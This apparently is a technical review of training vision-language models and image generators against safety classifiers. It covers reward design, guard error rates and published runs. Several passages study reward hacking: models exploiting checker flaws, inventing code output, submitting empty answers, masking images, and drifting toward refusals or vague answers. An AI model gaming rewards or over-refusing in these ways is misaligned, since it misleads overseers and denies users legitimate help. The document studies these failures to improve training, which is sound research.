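A developer can give partial credit for less severe harm, for example 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a mild violation and 0 for a severe one. This lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is unsafe. Partial credit requires a guard that can tell the levels apart, and someone has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. LlavaGuard, for example, doesn't output the four grades that its makers used to label their images.

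Normalisation also removes some of the information about severity. If six answers earn 1, one earns 0.5 and one earns 0, the advantages are about +0.54, −0.90 and −2.34, which reflects the difference in severity. But if seven answers earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.5, the eighth gets about −2.65, the same as it would get for a severe violation. When a group contains only two reward levels, the size of the gap between them has no effect on the advantages.

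The same thing happens when the partial credit is for something other than harm. Rong and colleagues' reward, which combines credit for tags and behaviour, can take seven values. If seven rollouts earn full marks and the eighth's only mistake is tagging a safe image as unsafe, the eighth gets a reward of 0.875 and its advantage is again −2.65.

Scoring each sentence could help locate the harm. ResponseGuard can judge an unfinished answer after every sentence, and in Na's test it stopped 95% of harmful answers before the end. It stopped half of those within the first 7% of their text, so a reward that penalised everything after the first warning would still penalise most of the text in those answers. ResponseGuard also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which makes it unreliable as a sentence-level reward at the threshold tested.

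Lek and colleagues locate harm more precisely by hiding one token at a time and measuring how much the guard's unsafe score drops. When they replaced the tokens that caused the largest drops, another guard classified 61% of the flagged prompts as safe, compared with 53% when they chose tokens by the first guard's attention. The method requires extra scoring for every token, and they tested it on prompts instead of answers.

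A helpfulness score can distinguish between safe answers, but its effect depends on how the developer combines it with the harmlessness score. Suppose both scores range from 0 to 1 and the developer adds them. A complete answer to a harmful request earns 0 + 1 and a refusal earns 1 + 0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Multiplying the scores also produces a tie, at 0. The developer could instead give every unsafe answer −1 and every safe answer its helpfulness score, which ranks a refusal above a harmful answer and a helpful safe answer above both.

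If the developer adds several scores, the one that varies most can dominate the total. A helpfulness score from 0 to 10 would usually outweigh a harmlessness label of 0 or 1. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) avoids this by normalising each score separately within the group before combining them. If one answer in a group of eight is harmful, it then gets −2.65 from the harmlessness label, however much the helpfulness scores vary. But separate normalisation magnifies small differences in each graded score, so noise in the helpfulness score could cause full-size updates even when the answers are equally helpful.

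## What do the guard's mistakes teach the model?

The guard's mistakes slow training but rarely reverse it when they are unrelated to an output's wording or look. They are more dangerous when they depend on these features, because the model can learn to produce whatever the guard wrongly accepts. A guard that wrongly flags helpful answers can also push the model towards refusals.

### Random mistakes

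Suppose a guard's mistakes are random, so that it misses the same share of every kind of harmful output and wrongly flags the same share of every kind of harmless one. With a 0-or-1 reward, a safe output earns 1 unless the guard wrongly flags it, so its average reward is one minus the false positive rate. An unsafe output earns 1 only if the guard misses it, so its average reward is one minus the recall. The difference between the two is

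$$(1 - \text{false positive rate}) - (1 - \text{recall}) = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = J$$

This is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. A perfect guard has a J of 1, and a guard that flags safe and unsafe outputs at the same rate has a J of 0. If J is negative, harmful outputs receive a higher average reward than harmless ones.

| Guard and test | J |
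|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses in Meta's test | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts in Meta's test | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard's images | 0.01 |
| LlavaGuard-7B, its own test | 0.82 |
| ShieldGemma 2, Google's violent images | 0.80 |
| LlavaGuard, Google's violent images and rules | 0.29 |

The value for prompts is included only for comparison, since a verdict on the prompt can't rank the answers to it. The two LlavaGuard rows show how much J depends on the outputs and rules in the test.

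Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does in GRPO. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ makes the average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs J/σ. If *p* is the probability of a bad output for a given prompt and η is the learning rate, their model of training gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever J is above zero, so bad outputs become rarer even with a poor guard, though more slowly when J is small. At J = 0 nothing changes on average, and below zero bad outputs come to dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while corrupting its rewards. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

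Results from other runs mostly agree. In one coding experiment from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score during training was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5% of the time and 0.851 when it made each 40% of the time. That is a small loss for a drop in J from 0.9 to 0.2, although the experiment used only one random seed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports a similar case in mathematics. A Qwen model reached 72% accuracy when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all were correct. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slow learning.

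J also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, though one may be worse than the other. The survey reports that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected good code and 14.6 when it mostly accepted bad code, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. For a guard, accepting bad outputs means missing harm, which is a false negative. These papers call it a false positive because their checkers look for correct answers rather than harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that its comparisons don't establish that either kind of error is generally preferable.

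False alarms can also slow learning late in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, the probability of harm eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of steps, if the guard never flags a safe output, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining harm to a hundredth would then take about 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times. However, the model assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, no advantage can go below −2.65, so the probability would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t* even with a perfect guard.

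### When harmful outputs become rare

A guard's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe, falls as successful training makes unsafe outputs rare. If a share *p* of outputs is unsafe, *R* is the guard's recall and *F* its false positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{R\,p}{R\,p + F\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to the two guards' results in their makers' tests, with Llama Guard 3 Vision judging responses and LlavaGuard-7B judging images.

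| Outputs that are unsafe | Truly unsafe among those Llama Guard 3 Vision flags | Truly unsafe among those LlavaGuard-7B flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 70% |
| 5% | 75% | 33% |
| 1% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |

Most of Llama Guard 3 Vision's flags are false alarms when fewer than about 1.7% of outputs are unsafe. For LlavaGuard-7B, the threshold is about 10%, so a generator that rarely produces unsafe images at the start of training could receive mostly mistaken penalties from the first step.

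Suppose a VLM writes 1,000 groups of eight answers and 0.1% of the answers are unsafe. Llama Guard 3 Vision would flag about 7 of the 8 unsafe answers and 128 of the 7,992 safe ones. About 127 groups would contain both safe and unsafe labels, compared with 8 under a perfect guard. Because the rewards would still vary from group to group, someone reading the training log could conclude that the model was still learning about safety, when nearly all the updates would come from false alarms.

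The guard is still 57 times as likely to flag a harmful answer as a harmless one, so the average update steers the VLM away from harmful answers. If the false alarms are random, they penalise all harmless answers equally often and mostly cancel out. But if the guard tends to flag harmless answers that name body parts, for example, late training would mainly teach the VLM to avoid naming them.

A developer could send flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate judge before applying the penalty. This would add little computation because the guard flags only about 135 of the 8,000 answers. If the second judge confirmed 90% of the truly unsafe answers and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, the share of penalties that fell on unsafe answers would rise from 5% to 34%. The second judge would not catch harm that the guard missed, because it would never receive those answers.

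### Mistakes that a model can learn to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific mistakes into an answer checker and used its verdicts to train two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They knew the right answers, so they could compare the flawed reward with the models' true accuracy throughout training.

| Mistake built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
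|---|---|
| Random errors | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

When the checker rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. A guard that wrongly flags bulleted lists might likewise teach a VLM to write in paragraphs, which would be a nuisance but not a safety problem.

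Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rollouts earned the same reward and training stalled. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept reasoning correctly. When it rewarded "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

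The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while a checker that accepted them on both sides only stalled progress, even though it made more mistakes. A guard with a J of 0.90 before training may therefore still work poorly as a reward.

J can fall during training even if the guard never changes. Suppose a guard catches 99% of openly harmful answers but only 20% of harmful answers that are worded indirectly. If nine in ten harmful answers are openly harmful at the start, the guard's recall is 91%. Training removes openly harmful answers faster because the guard penalises them more often. If they fall to one in ten of the remaining harmful answers, recall drops to 28%.

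When the guard's verdict is the only reward, training gives the model little incentive to produce harmful answers that the guard misses, because a refusal also gets the full reward, and more reliably. If the developer also rewards helpfulness, a harmful answer that the guard misses can get a higher reward than a refusal. This could explain why the two outside judges disagreed about the more helpful model in the Qwen3Guard experiment, although the published scores can't rule out that one judge was simply stricter.

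Whether a model finds a weakness depends on how often it already produces outputs that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests whether researchers can predict this before training, in runs where another language model's verdict is the only reward. The researchers built one judge to accept every answer that lacked the required box around the final result. The trained model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run with the same judge, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the flaw.

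This suggests checking the guard before training. A developer can sample many outputs from the model, have people or a stronger judge label them, and list the kinds of harm that the guard misses. The developer should start by fixing the kinds that the model already produces often. The paper also measures exploitation as a rise from the starting rate, so that the judge's initial mistakes don't count as something the model learned. The same adjustment would make sense for a guard.

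The guard's weakness has to be reliable as well as common for the model to learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues' models did not exploit a built-in mistake that occurred only half the time.

Ordinary judges have similar weaknesses that nobody built in. The survey describes a run in which five of ten repetitions collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that a language-model judge for mathematics wrongly accepted as correct. A more accurate safety guard would not prevent this kind of collapse, because an empty answer harms nobody and the guard should accept it.

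### Refusals and vague answers

The guard's mistakes favour refusals even on harmless questions, because a helpful answer contains more that the guard could wrongly flag. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the VLM writes four helpful safety warnings and four refusals. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of such warnings and no refusals, it has a 19% chance of flagging at least one of the four warnings. When it flags exactly one, GRPO penalises that warning and makes every refusal more likely. Over many groups, these mistaken penalties fall only on warnings, so the VLM learns to refuse.

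A vague answer is also less likely to be flagged than a specific one. "Be careful with chemicals" contains nothing to flag, while a list of the products that react with each other contains several words that also appear in dangerous instructions. Measuring the refusal rate wouldn't reveal a shift toward vague answers, because they aren't refusals.

The runs in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show how easily a developer could overlook the problem. When the guard supplied the only reward, refusals also rose in the mode where the model reasons first, from 6.5% to 95.2%. In direct-answer mode, the model's scores on standard tests hardly changed. Accuracy went from 19.1% to 19.5% on competition mathematics and from 41.7% to 42.0% on hard science questions, while the win rate on general chat requests fell by one point. A developer who tracked only the guard's verdicts and these tests would have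 concluded that the model was completely safe and as capable as before.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found over-refusal in VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on questions from nine safety datasets, including LlavaGuard's. One of their rewards scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A larger VLM, not used in that training, compared the trained models' answers with those from before training.

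The smallest model's reward kept rising while the quality of its answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. The outside judge classed 43% of its answers as reward exploitation, and 48% when the training questions were ambiguous. The largest model exploited the reward less often, in 18% of its answers, but 55% of its answers were worse than the starting model's. Among answers that received a higher reward than the starting model's, exploitation was more common than overall, which suggests that training created many of these failures.

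The reward in this experiment was a set of rules designed to encourage the model to refuse. The results show what happens when refusals are rewarded, but not how strongly a real guard would favour them. Adding checks to a reward can also increase exploitation. A reward that compared each answer with a reference answer reduced the smallest model's exploitation to 26%. Adding a keyword check for details from the image raised it to 28%, and from 31% to 37% on ambiguous questions.

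Training with a safety scorer doesn't always lead to widespread refusal. Han also used an off-the-shelf scorer, but rewarded useful answers to harmless requests. After 80 steps of standard GRPO, the VLM refused only 1.3% of harmless test requests, though it still gave harmful help on 8.9% of 1,037 adversarial prompts. When Han corrected the scorer's average error and enforced a limit on harmful answers, harmful help fell to 4.8% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 4.0%.

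### Surface cues

Guards can learn to rely on features that merely accompany harm or safety in their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets used to train text guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", and in GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on these examples could learn to treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety instead of judging the rest of the answer.

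Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can cause guards from several families to miss harmful content. If such a guard were used as a reward, it could teach a model to sound cautious without being safe. The weakness was smaller in two guards trained on data from Aegis2, a dataset whose creators added 5,200 varied safe responses, some of which explained the danger or offered other help. This variety could also make a guard less likely to flag a helpful warning, but Feng and colleagues did not test that.

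Images can also reveal the label. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five datasets in which safety should depend on both the picture and the request. Simple classifiers that used only coarse colour statistics reached an AUROC of 0.989 on VLGuard and 1 on MMSafeAware. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

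The researchers then paired each of 198 photographs with one benign and one harmful request, so the image no longer helped tell them apart. A classifier given a blank grey picture instead of the photograph still scored 0.96, because the wording of the requests revealed which were harmful. Other classifiers trained on one benchmark and tested on another scored between 0.48 and 0.67, little better than guessing.

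The classifiers tested were small ones that used the internal activations of general VLMs or simple image statistics, not guards. But a guard trained on the same data could learn the same cues and still do well on a test set from the same source. Reinforcement learning could change those cues without removing the harm, because an image generator controls the colours of its pictures and a VLM controls the wording of its answers.

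Chi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision is much easier to mislead through the response, which a VLM in training controls, than through the image.

### Checking the result

The verdicts of the guard that supplied the reward can't, on their own, reliably show whether the trained model is safe. Suppose Llama Guard 3 Vision flags 2% of a trained model's answers. If its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, about 0.4% of the answers are harmful. But if the model has shifted to harmful answers that the guard catches only 3% of the time, 30% of the answers could be harmful and the guard would still flag about 2%, with the same false positive rate.

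A second guard that plays no part in training can help catch harmful answers that the first one misses, if it makes different mistakes. Two guards that each miss 8.4% of harmful answers would both miss only 0.7% if their mistakes were independent. But Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine leading language-model judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones, because their mistakes overlap so much. Guards trained on similar refusals could both favor cautious wording. The second guard's recall on the harmful answers that the first guard misses matters more than its overall recall, because those answers tend to remain after training.

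Han never used the evaluation judge, a large Qwen model, as a reward, but did use its labels on training answers to correct the scorer, so the trained model might have learned that judge's preferences indirectly. To test this, Han repeated the correction with labels from a different model. In the version of GRPO used for this comparison, 6.6% of answers were harmful with the other model's labels and 6.1% with the original judge's, so the result did not depend much on which model supplied the labels.

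Han also had a person check the verdicts. The person could see the images, but agreed more closely with a judge that read only the text than with one that also received the image. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for the text-only judge and 0.71 for the other. A judge with more information may not be more accurate, so developers need to test the second judge too.

People can notice problems that no guard recognises, but they can read only a small sample. If an auditor reads 300 answers and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. The sample should include answers that the guard classified as safe, because reading only flagged answers would measure false alarms but miss undetected harm, which is the greater danger. It should also come from late in training, when the model has had the most time to adapt to the guard.

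Harmless test prompts reveal over-refusal if some of them look risky. Han used MOSSBench, a set of benign requests that VLMs tend to refuse. The main test had only 100 held-out requests, so a rise from 1% to 4% means three more refusals, and a developer would need a larger set to measure small changes. Someone also has to judge whether the answers are useful, because a refusal count won't detect vague ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which took its safety score from a moderation service, recommends adding ambiguous prompts to training to reduce refusals. It also uses a separate reward for answering them well.

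Even a real improvement in the trained model doesn't prove that the scorer recognises danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a safety score for simulated driving that compares camera images with captions, such as descriptions of a car on a racetrack. The score dropped about 20 steps before a collision, which looked like obstacle detection. But it dropped more when obstacles were far away than when they were near, and the drop mostly reflected that the camera view no longer resembled the racetrack scene in the captions.

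In a separate driving test, the researchers replaced the confidence value they computed from the score with a constant. The rate of serious failures stayed about the same. A developer using a guard could run a similar control by shuffling its verdicts among the rollouts in each group. If the model became just as safe with shuffled verdicts, the improvement would have to come from another part of the training.

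GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far a model can exploit the guard. It also limits useful changes, because it depends only on how much the output probabilities change. Random mistakes by the guard make this trade-off worse. They weaken the reward but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors can lower final accuracy in runs with such a penalty, whereas without one they would mostly slow training.

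Retraining the guard during the run, as *DeepSeekMath* does with its reward model, addresses the change in outputs directly. In one measure of how large that change can be, the survey reports that a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Retraining requires correct labels for the new outputs, which have to come from people or another judge because the guard would label the harm it misses as safe. If another judge supplies the labels, it can no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

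## What happened when image generators were trained against safety classifiers?

In published training runs, rewards from safety classifiers roughly halved the share of unsafe images generated from prompts that tend to produce them. About a fifth of the images were still unsafe. Rewards that measured only safety also made the images worse, so the more successful runs added rewards for image quality or for matching the prompt. None of these runs appears to have used LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma 2. The closest cases used older classifiers, mainly NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which estimates how likely an image is to be inappropriate.

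### Fifty steps and one reward

A diffusion model often takes 50 steps to turn noise into a picture. At each step the model predicts a slightly cleaner picture, and the software adds a little fresh noise to the prediction. The added noise makes the outcome of each step random, so each step has a probability that training can raise or lower. An algorithm called DDPO, which *ShieldDiff* (2024) uses, changes the model's weights in the direction

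$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

Here *c* is the prompt, *x*ₜ is the picture with *t* steps left, *x*₀ is the finished picture and *r* is its reward. The same reward multiplies every step. If the finished picture shows a gory wound, a negative reward makes all 50 steps less probable, including those that only laid out the background. GRPO replaces *r* with the advantage, which all the steps still share.

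### A nudity detector as the reward

*ShieldDiff*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a two-part reward. NudeNet detects exposed body parts in the finished picture, and each detection lowers the reward by an amount that depends on the body part. CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as vectors, measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Without the CLIP part, the pictures lost quality and followed the prompt less closely.

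The paper tested the model on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet found no nudity in 97.8% of the results, compared with 83.3% for SafeGen, an earlier method based on supervised training. The size of the improvement over the original Stable Diffusion is unclear because the paper gives no figure for it. The evaluation also wasn't independent of training, since NudeNet had supplied the reward.

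SafeGen's pictures also show why a nudity detector is a poor measure on its own. SafeGen learned to cover sexual content with a mosaic, which NudeNet does not detect as nudity. In one example, the model masked the whole picture for the prompt "beautiful woman".

Training also worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on ordinary captions, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 19.6 to 24.6 (lower is better). However, the images' predicted attractiveness to people improved from 4.68 to 4.92 on a ten-point scale.

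### Training a prompt rewriter

Instead of changing the generator, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a language model to rewrite risky prompts. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model first learned from 3,390 rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then trained it for 52 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each rewritten prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures, and the reward was

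$$R = 5(1 - q) + \min(0.31,\, m) - \beta D$$

where *q* is Q16's average score for inappropriate content, *m* is the CLIP match and *D* measures drift from the supervised version of the rewriter. The researchers capped the match at 0.31 because rewarding higher values made training unstable and left more inappropriate images.

The safety term dominates this reward, since lowering *q* by 0.062 is worth as much as the entire match term. The match term compares the picture with the rewritten prompt rather than the user's original one, so a rewriter that turned every request into "a bowl of fruit" could earn nearly the maximum score on both terms. Only the drift penalty and the short training discourage this.

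On 300 held-out I2P prompts, the share of images flagged as inappropriate by either Q16 or NudeNet fell from 49% to 24%. With the supervised rewriter alone it was 38%, so reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the improvement. The rewriter also worked with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was not used in its training, reducing the share from 45% to 25%. Of 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had refused, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 after rewriting and Midjourney accepted 19, though acceptance alone doesn't show that the images were safe.

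A rewriter that never receives the picture can change prompts that were already fine. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a 3-billion-parameter VLM that receives both the user's prompt and the picture it produced. The VLM either rewrites the prompt or keeps it. Its reward is the improvement in a combined Q16 and CLIP score, plus a small bonus for keeping the prompt, so a rewrite earns more only if it improves the score by more than the bonus. The CLIP part compares the picture with the user's original prompt, so replacing the request with an unrelated safe one, such as a bowl of fruit, lowers that part of the score.

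Giving the rewriter the image helped even before reinforcement learning. After supervised training, with up to three rounds of rewriting, 31% of images were inappropriate, compared with 38% for Wu and colleagues' rewriter at the same stage.

### A controller for a frozen generator

Han and Lee train a small network, with about 0.8 million parameters, that intervenes while the generator is producing an image. They don't change the prompt or the generator's weights. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the network intervenes nine times during the 50 generation steps.

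Each time, the generator predicts the noise to remove with the user's prompt, with no prompt, and with text describing unsafe content. Subtracting the no-prompt prediction from the other two shows which way the user's prompt and the unsafe text each push the picture. Where both push the same way, the software can remove the shared part. Elsewhere it leaves the prediction unchanged. The controller chooses only how much to remove, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1.

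The controller sets only one number at a time, so it has few ways to exploit a classifier. It cannot freely shift colours or textures to lower the unsafe score, as a generator with trainable weights could. However, anyone who has the generator's weights can run it without the controller. A single unsafe direction may also not be enough for a prompt that mixes several kinds of harm, as Han and Lee acknowledge.

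The safety score is 0.4 times NudeNet's score plus 0.6 times the score from OpenAI's moderation service, and an image counts as unsafe above 0.5. If NudeNet is certain that an image shows nudity, the moderation score only needs to exceed 0.17, but if an image shows violence without nudity and NudeNet gives it 0, the moderation score must exceed 0.83. The paper names the moderation endpoint as "text-moderation-latest", which suggests a text classifier, and does not explain how the endpoint scored images.

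### A reward at every step

During drawing, the combined score comes from the small prediction network described earlier, known as the probe. It works from the generator's compressed internal version of the picture, and it learned from 5,000 drawing processes without any intervention. Whenever the controller acts, it receives the reward

$$r_t = \lambda_t(\hat{s}_{\text{before}} - \hat{s}_{\text{after}}) - \text{intervention cost} - \text{distance from the original path}$$

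where *ŝ* is the probe's unsafe score. The weight λₜ rises from 0.1 to 1 during drawing, because early estimates resemble the final picture less. As a result, cutting the unsafe score from 0.6 to 0.2 earns 0.04 near the start and 0.4 near the end, which gives the controller a reason to wait.

The finished picture receives a further reward for its predicted attractiveness and its match with the prompt, minus the unsafe score from the full classifiers. The attractiveness score usually runs from 1 to 10 and the unsafe score runs from 0 to 1, but the two have the same weight. Unless Han and Lee rescaled the attractiveness score, one extra point of attractiveness raises the reward as much as changing a picture from completely unsafe to completely safe.

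The probe ranked unsafe pictures above safe ones 96% of the time and missed 4% of unsafe ones. Training the controller changed the pictures the probe scored, but these figures worsened only slightly, to 94% and 6%. Under attacks on the whole system, they worsened to 83% and 17%. The probe learned from NudeNet and the moderation service, so it also misses the harm they miss, and that harm does not lower the reward.

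If LlavaGuard replaced the teachers, its safe-or-unsafe rating might be enough to train a probe, because the probe learned mainly from whether the combined score was above 0.5 and only slightly from the exact value. The smaller LlavaGuard reportedly takes 0.075 seconds per image. At that speed, labelling ten estimates from each of 5,000 generation runs would take about an hour, and scoring the 20,000 finished pictures in training would take another 25 minutes. Running LlavaGuard at ten points in every picture instead of using a probe would take about four hours in training, which is manageable. But the controller also needs the score whenever someone uses the generator, and nine guard calls would add about 0.7 seconds to each picture.

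### What the controller achieved

The researchers trained on 1,400 unsafe I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions, then tested on 647 other I2P prompts. They also reworded the test prompts with four published attack methods. The table gives the share of images that Q16, which was not used in training, classified as inappropriate. SAFREE is an existing method that requires no training.

| Generator and prompts | No protection | SAFREE | Controller |
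|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, attack | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, original | 44% | 22% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, attack | 49% | 24% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, original | 45% | 22% | 22% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, attack | 53% | 21% | 18% |

The controller removed more than half of the inappropriate images in every row, but SAFREE removed about half without any reinforcement learning. The controller's lead over SAFREE is between zero and five percentage points. Results from the training classifiers are similar. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the original prompts, the paper reports 21% in the main comparison and 19% in a later table. The results for the seven kinds of harm average to 19%, which matches the later table.

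A 20% rate is still high for a service that generates many pictures. If each picture from such prompts had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, a batch of 25 would contain at least one unsafe picture 99.6% of the time.

Pictures from ordinary captions got slightly worse. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8 and the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. SAFREE's FID was 17.1.

Han and Lee then removed parts of the system one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Here the training classifiers judged safety.

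| Version | Unsafe, original prompts | Unsafe, attack prompts | FID | CLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19% | 17% | 15.8 | 0.31 |
| No rewards during drawing | 31% | 29% | 15.9 | 0.29 |
| No reward for the finished picture | 22% | 19% | 18.4 | 0.27 |
| Removes the whole unsafe direction | 23% | 20% | 17.8 | 0.27 |
| Controller without memory | 22% | 20% | 16.1 | 0.29 |

The rewards given during image generation mattered most for safety. Without them, the share of unsafe images fell only from 41% to 31%, less than half of the full improvement. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a single reward at the end. Another possible explanation, based on the reward weights, is that this final reward counted appearance far more than safety.

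Removing the reward for the finished picture barely changed safety, even though the full classifiers no longer contributed directly to the reward. The probe alone therefore supplied most of the useful safety signal. However, picture quality suffered more than in any other version.

On Stable Diffusion 3.0, Han and Lee set the controller to intervene every four steps. Intervening every three steps would have lowered the unsafe share from 23% to 17% and improved FID, but added about a quarter of a second per picture. Attacks that switch to an unsafe prompt partway through are harder to correct late in the process. With 25 steps left, the unsafe share was 33% with the controller and 72% without protection. With 15 steps left, it was 48% with the controller and 65% without protection.

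### Training without a safety classifier

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO on groups of 16 pictures. They used the method described earlier, which shifts unsafe prompts towards safe descriptions before measuring the match. The safe descriptions include "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and the unsafe ones describe nudity and sex. Their reward model is HPSv2, a version of CLIP that other researchers trained to predict which pictures people prefer, and no safety classifier contributes to the reward.

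On I2P, the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. NudeNet's detections fell from 646 to 31, or from 304 to 4 when feet, bellies and armpits are excluded. The paper's headline figure of 15 detections comes from a different version of the model, for which Q16 still classified 33.43% of images as inappropriate.

The model also got better at following complicated prompts. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Roughly two-thirds of that gain depended on the more than 7,100 training prompts that were similar to GenEval's, since a version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12%. The model improved most at drawing two objects together and got slightly worse at drawing the right number of objects.

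These results show that a generator can become much safer without a classifier in its reward. They don't show that a classifier would add nothing, because the comparison includes no version trained on a guard's verdicts. The nearest alternative used LLaVA, a general VLM, to check whether a picture matched an unsafe description. If it did, the picture lost five points. The researchers compared several rewards on nudity prompts, with NudeNet as the judge:

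| Reward | Average unsafe score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.9 |
| Match safe prompts and avoid unsafe ones | 0.246 | 99.6 |
| The same, with LLaVA's penalty | 0.151 | 103.4 |
| Only avoid matching unsafe prompts | 0.018 | 167.5 |
| Steering towards safe descriptions | 0.002 | 98.5 |

Adding LLaVA's penalty to the reward made the model safer but occasionally caused distorted pictures. Kumar and colleagues attribute the distortion to the penalty being discrete and non-differentiable. Non-differentiability should not matter, because GRPO never differentiates the reward. The size of the penalty is a more likely cause. If LLaVA flags one picture in a group of 16, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 1.2. Two unflagged pictures whose match scores differ by 0.05 then differ by only 0.04 in advantage, so the model learns almost nothing from the group about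 matching the prompt. Using a smaller penalty or normalising the two scores separately might have avoided this.

An image guard could also catch unsafe pictures that come from safe-looking prompts. Under the formula in the paper, steering changes the reward only for prompts that look unsafe. If "beautiful woman" produces a nude picture, the reward still measures only how well the picture matches the words, plus whatever human preferences HPSv2 learned. A classifier that scores the picture itself would penalise it whatever the prompt said. Steering also worked less well on some harms than others. The rate at which Q16 flagged images fell by 81% for sexual content but by only about a third for harassment and illegal activity, perhaps because most of the unsafe training prompts concerned nudity. A guard with explicit rules for those harms might do better, but nobody has tested this.

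Steering also has weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the short list of safe phrases with a more varied one, the GenEval score fell sharply to 10.8%. Even in the main run, FID on ordinary captions worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. The researchers attribute the increase to training on generated pictures, which differ from the photographs used to compute FID. HPSv2 may also have contributed, since training on it oversaturated the colours in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

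### Pictures that are safe but broken

The clearest failure occurred when the model was rewarded only for avoiding unsafe prompts. Kumar and colleagues found that it drew blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe, which is equivalent to refusing every request. The pictures' average unsafe score from NudeNet was only 0.018.

Adding a quality score to the reward discourages this, but a large enough safety gain can still outweigh a loss of quality. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) sets minimum scores instead. The system checks a picture while the generator draws it, marks unsafe regions and has a second model repaint them. It proposes five repairs and accepts one only if it improves the safety score by more than 0.01 and meets the minimum scores for visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt. A repair that turns the region into a grey smear should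 fail, however safe it looks. If all five fail, the system keeps the original picture, even if it is unsafe.

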